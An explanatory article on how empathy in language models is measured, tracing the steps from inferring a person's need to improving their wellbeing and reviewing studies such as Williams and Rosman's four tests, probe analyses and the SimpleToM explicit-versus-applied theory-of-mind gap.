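# Measuring empathy in language models: inferring others' needs and changing their wellbeing

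## The steps between understanding a need and improving someone's life

Psychologists and the general public use "empathy" for several responses to other people: knowing what someone feels, feeling it with them, caring about it, and showing them that you care. Researchers now also apply the word to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text using patterns learned from large amounts of human writing. Their interest is partly practical, since surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* found that almost one in four American adults and 13% of adolescents have turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

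Researchers test empathy in language models in very different ways. Some give a model a short story and ask what the character feels. Others have readers rate the model's replies, and a few track how people fare after talking to it. Treating a good result on one kind of test as evidence about the others requires an argument, because many things can go wrong between understanding a person's need and leaving that person better off.

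### One word, many things

In *Empathy*, Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) compared 43 definitions from the psychological literature. The definitions differed on whether empathy is a matter of thought or feeling, whether the observer's emotion has to match the other person's, and whether empathy includes doing anything.

Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, illustrates the same confusion with an example. Over lunch, a friend tells you, in tears, that she is losing her job. You know that she is hurt and scared. You may imagine how this is for her, or how it would be for you. You may also start to cry, grow uneasy because your own employer has been talking about cuts, or feel sorry for her. Researchers have used the word "empathy" for each of these responses. Batson traces the confusion to their using it to answer two different questions: how one person can know what another is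 thinking and feeling, and what leads one person to respond with care to another's suffering. Knowing what someone feels does not guarantee a caring response. Cuff and colleagues note that psychopaths can use a sound understanding of other people's emotions to manipulate them.

The vocabulary of empathy invites two mistakes, which psychologists call the "jingle fallacy" (assuming that two things are the same because they share a name) and the "jangle fallacy" (assuming that one thing is two because it has two names). The Association for Psychological Science reports that the psychologist Mark Davis and his coauthors find both in empathy research and want researchers to name the narrower construct whenever they make a claim. Batson describes a case of jangle, in which some scholars call a state "empathy" and others call the same state "sympathy."

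The phrase "affective empathy" is an example of jingle, since work on language models uses it for different things. Cuff and colleagues use it for the experience of an emotion. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, define it as the ability to generate a response that suits the other person's state. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) maps it onto the "emotional reactions" of EPITOME, a scheme for coding written replies, where the term covers expressions of warmth, concern and care. That survey also reports studies in which models did worse on affective than on cognitive empathy. A model could therefore show weak affective empathy in its questionnaire answers and strong affective empathy in the warmth of its writing, without contradiction. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, in *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*,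 moved empathy-detecting models between tasks built on different theories and found that the theoretical differences had a significant effect on performance.

Three terms need fixed definitions. Cognitive empathy is accurately inferring what another person feels, thinks or needs. Researchers usually check the inference against the person's own account, but Batson points out that this account may itself be mistaken. A friend who says they aren't angry may be wrong. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling. In a model, researchers can score only how it expresses such a feeling or how it answers a questionnaire. Compassionate action is an action taken in response to another person's need and meant to improve their state.

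Expressed empathy is the understanding and care that raters find in the wording of a reply. Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for the recipient reports feeling. Therapy researchers often measure perceived empathy with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, and *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* gives a sample item that clients rate, "My therapist usually sensed or realized what I was feeling". Wellbeing is how a person is doing. One study may measure it as mood and another as loneliness, life satisfaction or symptoms, so a claim about wellbeing means little unless the reader knows which was measured.

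None of these measures settles whether a model feels anything. A model could answer correctly about grief, write a tender sentence or make a user feel understood whether or not it has feelings. Questionnaires do not help much, because a model trained on human writing can produce the answers a feeling human would give. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users, most of whom thought that AI lacked the resonating and caring they considered essential to human empathy. The researchers state that they do not try to assess whether the systems have empathy of any kind. The Association for Psychological Science's article states that language models have no emotions. That may be right, but empathy scores cannot support the claim.

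### The chain

The idea that empathy happens in steps, and that something can get lost at each, comes from research on psychotherapy. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) described three phases: one person inwardly resonates with what another is expressing, then tries to convey that understanding, and the other person then takes it in. Barrett-Lennard saw room for "considerable slippage" between the phases, and explained how it happens in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993). A therapist may understand a client well but say nothing, because the client is pressing anxiously on or the session ends. Even when the therapist expresses the understanding well, the client may receive it altered or not at all.

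He therefore expected measures taken at different phases to agree only loosely, and he cited evidence that outside judges' ratings of therapists' empathy usually correlated weakly with clients' own reports, and sometimes not at all. He also expected the last phase, being understood and knowing it, to be the most closely related to any benefit. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients gave their clinicians' empathy an average of 85.5, while the clinicians gave themselves 61.9. The two sets of ratings were barely correlated (0.12), which suggests that someone else's score is a poor guide to the recipient's experience. Patients' ratings were associated with lower anxiety after the consultation, satisfaction and emotional wellbeing, but clinicians' ratings of themselves were not. These associations are limited evidence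 of a benefit, because the same patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the outcomes, and a patient who leaves in good spirits may rate everything higher.

For a language model, the chain needs more steps at both ends, and each step has its own kind of test. A person has a need, and the model infers it, uses the inference, and writes a reply or takes an action. The person receives the reply or action, and their state may or may not change, both immediately and later.

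| Link | What a test of it examines | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers the need | Answers to questions about a person in a described situation | Whether the inference affects anything the model does |
| The model uses the inference | Whether its advice or choices fit the need it has identified | How the reply reads |
| The model words a reply | Ratings by human readers, or by a model judge (a language model that scores replies against a written rubric) | How the person addressed takes it |
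| The model acts | What it does when it could help, above all when helping has a cost | Whether the help works |
| The person receives it | The recipient's own report of feeling understood | Whether anything improves |
| The person's state changes now | Mood or distress right after the conversation | Whether the change lasts |
| The person's state changes later | The same kind of measure days or weeks on, beside a comparison group | Which earlier link produced the change |

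Some tests replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that plays someone in need and reports how that character's state changes. These tests simulate how a person receives a response and how their state changes immediately afterwards, but they don't change any real person's life.

*ZenGen* (2026), a technical report that introduces a benchmark of social reasoning, criticises both tests of inference and tests that score the overall result of an interaction. It argues that tests of inference typically check whether a model can name a belief or emotion in a short vignette, and rarely check whether the inference then guides behaviour. In tests that score the overall result, a model can earn credit for being agreeable or cautious without having understood the situation. When it fails, the score does not show whether it misread the people involved or chose a poor strategy.

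Researchers can also look inside a model to study the gap between inferring a need and using that inference. Bollepally and colleagues worked with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and ten emotions. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the emotion in a written description from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe was right 63.6% of the time on new examples, compared with 10% by chance and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words in the text, so part of the result came from vocabulary. For each emotion, they then computed the direction in which the model's activity for that emotion differs from its average activity, and measured how closely the user's message and the model's reply aligned with that direction. The average similarity fell from 0.239 for messages to 0.125 for replies. It fell most for fury and rose slightly for gratitude.

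The information is present but only partly carries over into the reply. Even a model that used its inference perfectly might show this drop, since a good reply to a furious person need not itself be furious. Determining whether a model used or neglected its inference therefore requires checking whether the reply serves the person's need.

### A nurse asks for an email

Suppose a nurse on a night shift asks a chatbot for help with an email to her ward manager. She wants to swap her Thursday night shift. She mentions that her mother has just been diagnosed with a serious illness and that the first appointment with the consultant is at nine on Friday morning, but she asks only for help with the email.

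When given the case as a test question, a model may correctly answer that she is frightened and short of time, that she needs Thursday night free so she can be awake on Friday, and that she needs the manager's answer soon. But when asked for the email, the same model may use none of these inferences and write a generic template that cites "personal reasons", never mentions Friday and sets no date for a reply.

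A better model writes the right email, with the date, a request for an answer by Tuesday, and as much of the reason as a manager needs. But it adds a cheerful line about work-life balance when it gives the user the email. The model used what it inferred about the user's need to write the email but not to choose the tone of its reply, and anyone rating the reply for expressed empathy would mark it down.

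A well-worded reply can express a lot of empathy without the user perceiving much. Suppose the reply opens with four gentle sentences about how hard the news must be and asks how she is holding up. Raters who read it at a desk give it top marks. She reads it at three in the morning, between patients, after keeping her composure all night by not thinking about the news, and finds it intrusive. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) has the kind of data needed here, because users recorded both how much empathy they wanted for each task and how much they perceived. Without knowing how much empathy a user wanted, a rater cannot tell whether a reserved reply is suitably restrained or cold.

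Or the model gets this right too, writing one sentence about her mother and then the email. She feels understood, so perceived empathy is high, but she is as frightened as before because the diagnosis has not changed. Alternatively, she does feel calmer once the email has gone, and a mood scale would pick up this immediate improvement. Then on Wednesday the manager turns down the swap, she misses the appointment, and two weeks later she is sleeping badly.

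A person can also benefit when some of the steps are missing. A model whose reply is curt and expresses no care may still write a sound email that gets her the swap, and she may be better off for weeks because she was in the room on Friday. Barrett-Lennard made a related point about his own phases, which he said do not form a closed system in which each step drives the next. A low score on a middle step is a reason to check the later steps, but it doesn't prove that the person was harmed.

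### Willing, fitting, effective

The word "compassion" covers three things that are separate in the nurse's case: being willing to help, choosing an action that fits the need, and having the intended effect. This is partly because of how compassion is defined. *What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?* (Strauss, Lever Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the main accounts and proposed five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that suffering is universal, feeling for the person, tolerating one's own discomfort, and "motivation to act/acting to alleviate suffering". The last element includes both wanting to help and acting on it. Definitions of empathy in medical education can be similarly broad. *Exploration and confirmation of the latent variable structure of the Jefferson scale*, a study of a widely used questionnaire, defines empathy as an understanding of the patient combined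 with a capacity to communicate that understanding and an intention to help.

A language model's offer to help does not by itself show that it is willing to help. Testing willingness requires a situation where the model can do something for the person and has some reason not to. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, instructed a model to improve replies along a "compassionate" dimension, which they defined as understanding and sharing another's feelings and being moved to help. Model judges then compared the text of two replies and picked the more empathetic one. In one example, a person's bag had split and dropped their tacos on the ground. The model Mixtral replied that it was sorry and had been there too, and asked whether it could do anything to help get a new taco. A human rater gave this the top score. The offer is kind, but the model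 had no evident means of getting anyone a taco, and the test could not show whether it would have gone to any trouble if it had.

An agent can be fully willing to help and still offer help that doesn't fit the need. Batson observes that feeling for someone requires a belief about their state, but the belief need not be accurate. Action based on a false belief is likely to go wrong. A model trying to help the nurse may give her a helpline number if it thinks she is asking for emotional support, or draft a complaint about the rota if it thinks she is overworked. To score fit, a tester needs an independent standard of what she needed, and her request alone is not enough. She asked for a swap, but a few days of family leave might have suited her better, if her hospital offers it. She might also have good reasons she did not type for preferring the swap.

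The effect depends on things outside the model. The nurse's email will fail, however well written, if the ward has nobody to cover Thursday, and it will succeed despite clumsy wording if a colleague was hoping for the extra shift. How one nurse's fortnight goes is therefore very little evidence about the model that helped her. To credit the model with an effect, a researcher has to follow many people in her position and compare them with a control group of similar people who did something else, such as writing the email themselves.

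## Testing whether a model infers what someone feels and needs

In an inference test, the tester gives the model a description of a person, such as a short invented story (a vignette) or a transcript of something a real person said, and asks a question about that person. The tester then scores the model's answer against an answer key. The key deserves the most attention because testers decide on the right answer in quite different ways.

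### Who decides the right answer

A test item about the nurse from the previous section could read, "A nurse learns that her mother is seriously ill and will see a consultant on Friday. What is she most likely to feel?" The options are fear, sadness, guilt and anger.

An expert could use a theory of emotion to decide the correct answer to a test item. In appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, for example whether they wanted it and whether the outcome is settled. A bad outcome that is still uncertain produces fear, so the correct answer is "fear". A tester could instead give the item to a few hundred people and treat their most common answer as correct. If 55% of them choose sadness, a model that answers "fear" is marked wrong. This second method measures agreement with common opinion, which should favor a system trained to predict what people write. It also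 penalizes anyone who notices something that most people miss.

The tester could instead ask the nurse what she feels. Perhaps she mostly feels guilty, because her mother had complained of pain since the spring and the nurse had told her not to worry. In that case the expert and the crowd would be wrong about her, even if they are right about nurses in general.

The psychologist William Ickes studied "empathic accuracy", how closely one person's inferences match what another person actually thinks and feels. Those inferences can only be checked against that other person's own report. *Empathy*, a 2011 review by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, describes two ways of measuring empathic accuracy in psychotherapy. In the older method, a therapist fills in a personality scale or symptom list as they think the client would, and the researcher compares it with the client's own answers. In the method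 associated with Ickes's later work, the client goes back over a recording of the session and reports what they were experiencing, and the researcher compares these reports with what the therapist or an observer inferred.

A vignette test cannot measure empathic accuracy in this sense, because an invented character cannot report what they feel. It measures knowledge of what people usually feel. A model needs that knowledge, but can have it and still misread the person it is talking to. Self-reports can be mistaken, but they are the only one of the three answer keys that depends on the particular person.

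Suppose the nurse rereads her conversation with the chatbot the next day and writes down what she was thinking or feeling at five points. The model guesses at each point from the conversation so far. Raters then give each guess 0 if it differs from her report, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. With *n* guesses and scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the accuracy is:

$$\text{accuracy} = 100 \times \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{2n}$$

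If the five scores are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 1, they total 6 out of 10, so the accuracy is 60%. Some of this will come from knowing how people generally react to bad news. To find out how much, the tester can score the same guesses against the reports of a different nurse in a similar position. If the accuracy is still 40%, only 20 percentage points came from reading this nurse in particular.

The model's score also depends on the formula. Suppose the nurse rates her fear at 4, her anger at 1 and her guilt at 3, and the model guesses 5, 2 and 4. Every guess is one point too high, but the model still gets a perfect score if the tester reports the correlation between the two sets of ratings instead of the average error.

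### Williams and Rosman's four tests

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave four standard psychological tests to eleven models between June and November 2024. The models ranged from the tiny TinyLlama to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the strongest and are now several generations old. Three tests measured cognitive empathy, and the fourth, a questionnaire, was meant to measure affective empathy. Williams and Rosman took the human scores from earlier publications instead of testing people themselves.

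| Test | What the model does | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories Revised (out of 4) | Explains white lies, double bluffs, persuasion and misunderstandings in short stories | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (British 8-year-olds) |
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (share correct) | Picks the emotion a situation would produce | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (psychology students in Sydney) |
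| Seeing Emotions in the Eyes (share correct, averaged over six emotions) | Identifies emotions in images | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 (master's students in Milan) |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (total) | Describes its own emotional responses | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | About 44.5 (psychology undergraduates) |

Williams and Rosman's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that large models consistently outperformed humans, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy. On the Strange Stories, every human group consisted of children, and the best-scoring group was British 8-year-olds. The results therefore don't show whether the models are better than adults at tasks such as spotting a double bluff. All three strong models also got full marks in every category. Because of this ceiling effect, the test cannot rank them against each other or against anything better.

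The comparison with psychology students comes from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, whose answer key is based on expert theory. GPT-4o beat the students by a little less than one standard deviation of their scores. Claude and Gemini scored about the same as the students, and Copilot, another large model, scored well below them, at 0.59. On the images, GPT-4o's advantage over the Milan students was not statistically significant, and the other two models did worse than the students. Gemini recognised happiness only 6% of the time. The students were better than all three models at recognising fear.

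The models may also have been trained on some of the material, since researchers have been publishing and discussing these tests for years. Williams and Rosman started a new chat for each test and reordered the material. This guards against some shortcuts but would not stop a model from reproducing an answer from its training data.

The strongest models of 2024 were good at identifying what people typically feel and mean, and GPT-4o was better at it than the average psychology student. But none of the four tests took its correct answers from a real person's own account of a particular moment.

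### When a model fills in an empathy questionnaire

The fourth test, the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, produced the widest gap. GPT-4o scored 14, against about 44.6 for female and 44.5 for male psychology undergraduates. Williams and Rosman asked the models to respond as if evaluating their own emotional experiences, and interpreted the low scores as weak affective empathy.

The questionnaire's scoring makes that reading doubtful. Respondents rate how often they feel or react as each of sixteen statements describes, and each answer is worth 0 to 4 points. Half the statements describe a lack of empathy, so their scores are reversed. Answering "never" to every statement should therefore give 32, yet five of the eleven models scored exactly 0. With normal scoring, a model gets 0 only by choosing the least empathetic answer to every statement, which would be odd for a chatbot. It seems more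 likely that some models declined to answer and received no points, or that "never" counted as zero even on the reversed statements, but the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

Even with clean scoring, the answers would show how a model describes itself. Developers influence this when they train a chatbot to deny having feelings or to talk warmly about them, and users can influence it by asking the model to answer as a devoted nurse would. Neither change necessarily affects how well the model reads other people, which the questionnaire doesn't test because it includes no one else for the model to read.

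Psychologists can defend such questionnaires for humans by checking whether high scorers behave differently from low scorers. That evidence doesn't carry over to language models, whose answers might not be linked to their behaviour. The link is not always strong in people either. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, people playing therapists rated their own empathy higher when the session was meant to focus on emotions than when it was meant to focus on solutions, but their clients' ratings of them hardly differed, at 58.4 and 58.2. Self-ratings may partly reflect the role a person believes they are playing, which is a concern for chatbots too because they are always playing a role.

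### Asking about needs

The questions in the three cognitive tests are about emotions or why a character said something. Like most inference tests, these tests don't cover what anyone needs.

EmpatheticDialogues, a large collection of conversations that researchers use to build and test models, shows the difference between inferring what someone feels and inferring what they need. In one of its descriptions, a person has just been laid off and mentions needing the paycheck. The label is "sad", so a model that picks "sad" from a list of ten emotions is marked correct, even if it doesn't infer what the person needs.

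An evaluator can then give the model the same description and ask what would help this person most over the next two weeks: money to cover the rent, job leads, advice on challenging the dismissal, or someone to talk to. A sad person might need any of these, but a careful reader would notice that the remark about the paycheck suggests money. A model could therefore recognize the sadness and miss the need. It could also mistake the sadness for anger and still work out that the person should apply for unemployment benefits this week.

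Answers about needs are harder to mark than answers about emotions. A tester can offer ten emotion words to choose from, but what a person needs depends on their savings, their family, the local job market and much else that the description leaves out. People are also more likely to be wrong about what they need than about what they feel. The nurse asked for a swap, for example, but family leave might have suited her better. A tester could ask the laid-off person what they wanted, ask an employment adviser what would have helped, and ask the person again a month later. The three answers might well differ, so a test that reported all of them would be messier than an emotion test, but closer to what a helpful model has to work out.

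### Looking for the inference inside the model

A model's internal activity, like its answers to test questions, can be a sign of what it has inferred. Bollepally and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal activity as it processed descriptions from EmpatheticDialogues. The probe identified emotions somewhat better than a classifier that used only the words.

They trained a separate probe at each of the model's 29 levels of processing. At the first level, where the model has done little more than look up each word, the probe scored 54.5%, almost exactly the same as the word-based classifier. Accuracy peaked at layer 11 and was broadly similar from layer 8 to layer 17. The model's processing therefore added about nine percentage points to the accuracy obtained from vocabulary alone.

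Confusing two similar emotions is a smaller error than confusing two very different ones. In tests on pairs of emotions, where guessing would give 50%, the probe separated lonely from furious 98.8% of the time but afraid from terrified only 60.3%. The word-based classifier did slightly better on that last pair. A score that gives no credit for answering "afraid" when the label is "terrified" will make a model look worse at reading people than it is.

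The researchers then gave the model the opening lines of 200 conversations and had it write replies of one or two sentences. As it wrote, the model gave emotion-related words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as the other words there. (Attention is how heavily the model weights each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one.) The researchers also checked which of the ten emotions the model's internal representation of each message and reply most resembled. The labelled emotion was the closest match for 50.5% of the messages and 36.5% of the replies. It was the closest match for 85% of replies to grateful people and none of the replies to devastated people.

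The zero doesn't mean that the model lost the information that people were devastated, since a good reply need not express the user's emotion and the prompt told the model to act as a medical assistant. There were also only 20 replies for each emotion. To find out whether the model used the information, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by altering its internal representation of anger and checking whether the reply changes. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their findings as correlational.

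Their material also shows how test items can be impossible to answer from the text provided. The opening line "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" has the label "furious", and another, about a car that broke down on the way to work, has the label "grateful". The labels describe the whole situation, and the rest of each story presumably explains them. A person who saw only the opening line would get both wrong. A low score on such items reflects missing information as much as poor inference, and a correct answer from a model would be a reason for suspicion.

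### When the user says who they are

Users often reveal their age, gender or background, and this may change how a model interprets their story. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* using 300 personal accounts of emotional experiences from the ISEAR survey. They masked words that gave the emotion away, attached 315 personas combining age, gender and culture to the accounts, and asked four models to name the emotion. The correct answer was the emotion the writer of the account had reported feeling.

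The models matched the writer's own label only 12% to 18% of the time. This looks dreadful next to the scores in the previous tests, but the models could answer with any word they liked, so a near-synonym of the label could count as a miss. The researchers therefore also converted each answer into intensities on eight basic emotions. "Angry", for example, becomes 0.824 for anger and 0.469 for disgust, while "ashamed" becomes 0.719 for sadness and 0.438 for disgust. They could then measure how far a persona shifted the answer. (They call this shift "affective" and use "cognitive" for the quality of the reply, which is close to the reverse of how Williams and Rosman use the words.)

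Personas from Confucian cultures had the most consistent effect. In Llama-3-70B, adding the Confucian label lowered the anger the model inferred by 0.035 when it was the only attribute, and by 0.041 when the persona also had an age and gender. The effect of gender changed direction depending on whether the persona had other attributes. "Female" raised inferred anger by 0.007 on its own but lowered it by 0.006 in a fuller persona, and "male" did the opposite.

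Since "angry" scores 0.824 for anger, the average would drop by 0.041 if the model's answers for about 15 of the 300 accounts changed from "angry" to a word with no anger in it. The gender shifts correspond to two or three accounts. Malik and colleagues call the change in how the model perceives anger across genders "marked", which seems too strong. But larger changes can cancel out in an average, and a 5% change in how often a chatbot detects anger in a whole cultural group could matter if it holds up in real use.

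Shifting an inference according to a person's group could make it more accurate, if groups really do tend to react differently to the same event. The study can't settle this for individual accounts, because each had a single author, and the author's label doesn't show what a teenage boy from another continent would have felt. Malik and colleagues instead compared the shifts with published findings about groups and found a loose match. The models inferred stronger emotions for younger personas, as the research would suggest, but they did not reproduce the high anger that survey data show for African-Islamic countries, and the low anger they inferred for Confucian cultures contradicted the same data.

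A better test would collect accounts from people in each group, along with their own reports of what they felt and needed, and compare the model's accuracy for each group with and without the demographic information. This would show directly whether the information makes the model more accurate for some people and less accurate for others.

### Does accuracy predict who gets better?

Decades of research on therapist empathy and client outcomes give some idea of how much a high inference score matters. Elliott and colleagues' 2011 review combined 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found an average correlation of 0.31 between therapist empathy and outcome, so empathy accounted for about 9% of the variation in how clients did. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updated that review and found a correlation of 0.28 across 82 samples and 6,138 clients.

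The 2011 review also broke the result down by how researchers had measured empathy.

| Measure of the therapist's empathy | Average correlation with outcome | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Outside observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

The correlation for accuracy was not distinguishable from zero and was significantly lower than the one for clients' ratings. The 2018 update again found that ratings from clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than accuracy did. Feeling understood therefore appears to matter much more to a client's outcome than the therapist's accuracy does.

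I would not lean on the 0.08 too heavily, though, and neither should anyone who builds inference tests.

It rests on five sets of results from the older method, in which a therapist guesses how the client would fill in a scale. As of 2011, no outcome study had used the recordings that Ickes's method requires. A therapist who is poor at predicting a client's answers to a personality scale could still be very good at noticing when the client is close to tears. In *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019), clients reported more symptoms at the next session when their therapists had misjudged their positive emotions, which suggests that accuracy about feelings does matter.

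The advantage of clients' ratings may also be smaller than it appears, because some of the outcomes in the 2011 review were clients' ratings too, including their satisfaction with therapy. Clients also have trouble separating empathy from other things they like about a therapist. An earlier review that Elliott and colleagues cite found that clients' empathy ratings correlated 0.62 with how genuine they thought the therapist was, and 0.53 with how warmly they felt regarded.

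Still, accuracy might predict little even with perfect measurement because, as Barrett-Lennard described, a therapist can understand a client but fail to convey it. Conveying it in a standard form does not seem to be enough either. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between whether therapists reflected clients' feelings back to them and how effective the therapy was. They suspect that the effect of a reflection depends on whether the therapist times it well and adjusts when the client signals that it was wrong.

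## From a correct inference to using it

A model can correctly infer that someone is unaware of a danger, yet predict that they will act as if they knew about it. Researchers find such failures by asking the model two kinds of question about the same person. Explicit questions are about what the person knows, feels or wants. Applied questions are about something that depends on that state of mind, such as what the person will do or whether they acted reasonably, and the model has to notice the dependence without being told. The inference tests in the previous section relied mostly on explicit questions.

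### Mary buys the chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test in which both kinds of question turn on the same fact. (The "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others.) In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

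1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Mary isn't aware of the mould, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. All three answers follow from the can being opaque. The story doesn't mention this, and it avoids words such as "sees" or "thinks" that would draw attention to it. A model that predicts Mary will report the mould is answering as though she knew what the reader learns in the first sentence.

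The full set has 1,147 stories and 3,441 questions. The stories cover ten kinds of situation in which people lack information, such as buying a second-hand item with a hidden flaw or sitting an exam while someone cheats on another floor. Gu and colleagues had four language models write 3,600 candidate stories. They kept a story only if three human annotators all agreed that the character would probably miss the key information and would act differently if they had it.

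Ten models took the test in 2024, and a later version of the paper extended the results to 21. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on every question.

| Model | Results first published | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2024 | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
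| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | Later version | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1 | Later version | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Later version | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | Later version | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

In 2024 the strong models almost always identified what the character was unaware of, but most did much worse at predicting the character's behaviour and worse still at judging it. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judging behaviour, where guessing would score about 50%, so it was systematically giving the wrong answer.

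Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier. These results include no model newer than GPT-5, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

Low judgment scores could also come from a tendency to answer negatively. Every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key information, so the right answer about awareness is always "no" and the right judgment is always "reasonable". A model that tends to answer negatively would score very well on awareness and very badly on judgment without considering what the character knows. Gu and colleagues left out characters who do know because a model could get those stories right from the facts alone, but including some would still expose this tendency. The behaviour question is less vulnerable because its two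 options are actions, so a drop there is better evidence that a model has failed to use what it inferred.

### Putting a number on the gap

In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, defined the gap as a model's accuracy on explicit questions minus its accuracy on applied questions:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{acc}_{\text{explicit}} - \text{acc}_{\text{applied}}$$

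On SimpleToM, applied accuracy is the average of a model's scores on the behaviour and judgment questions. GPT-4o averages 32.4%, which is 63.2 percentage points below its 95.6% accuracy at inferring mental states. For GPT-5, the gap is 46.3 points.

The gap is uninformative without the two scores used to calculate it. A model that gets 95% on both kinds of question has a gap of zero, but so does a model that gets 35% on both because it understands little.

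Saxena and colleagues tested three fairly small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), on four existing datasets. One of these, Hi-ToM, is about nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks, and has no matching explicit questions, so it yields no gap. The other three gave these results:

| Dataset | Explicit question | Applied question | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
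|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Is the character aware? | What will they do, and was it reasonable? | 83.4 − 62.4 = 21.0 | 99.4 − 27.5 = 71.9 | 100.0 − 36.4 = 63.6 |
| OpenToM | What is a character's attitude to an event? | What does the character think has changed? | 46.5 − 38.0 = 8.5 | 46.1 − 40.9 = 5.2 | 35.1 − 35.9 = −0.8 |
| DynToM | What is a character's state of mind in one scene? | How does it change across scenes? | 30.5 − 37.8 = −7.3 | 29.6 − 15.9 = 13.7 | 16.6 − 11.7 = 4.9 |

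GPT-oss-20B has almost no gap on OpenToM because it does badly on both kinds of question. Its gap on DynToM is also small, but it scores only slightly above chance on the explicit questions and below chance on the applied ones. Each DynToM question has seven or eight options, so guessing would score about 14%.

The OpenToM figure also measures something different from the SimpleToM figure. In Saxena and colleagues' example, Amir likes scarves and watches Diego move one from a basket to a donation bin. The explicit question is how Amir feels, and the applied question is how he thinks the basket's fullness has changed. Knowing that Amir is displeased does not help answer the applied question, so a model could get one right and the other wrong without having failed to use a correct inference.

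Even on SimpleToM, the size of the gap depends on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues asked models to reply with the letter of an option, and their scores for Llama-3.1-8B give a gap of about 42 points. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option's wording, and found a gap of 72 points for the same model on the same stories. The gap has the same direction under both methods, but the 30-point difference between them is larger than many differences between models, so any reported gap should be accompanied by the scoring method.

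### Why the inference goes unused

A model might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a state of mind to a behaviour, which Saxena and colleagues call a capacity limitation. Or it might have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it consistently, which they call latent competence. A tester can help tell these apart by giving the model hints and seeing which of them raise its score. Gu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o are the most revealing:

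| Help given to GPT-4o | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state | 47.3 | 14.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 | 39.2 |
| A reminder of its own answer about awareness | 82.8 | 42.2 |
| An instruction to think step by step about who is aware of what | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| The reminder and that instruction together | 93.5 | 94.7 |

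GPT-4o could make the inference and work out what followed from it, but usually didn't use it unless the prompt pointed to awareness. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain most of its failures to predict behaviour. The reminder contains only a question and the answer GPT-4o had already given, yet it raises accuracy on behaviour prediction from chance to 82.8%. The instruction to think about who is aware of what works better still, even though it doesn't include that answer.

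In one example of this failure, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o was told to think step by step, and it reasoned that the neighbour would be concerned about safety and would therefore keep away and call animal control. None of its steps addressed how the neighbour could know about the snake.

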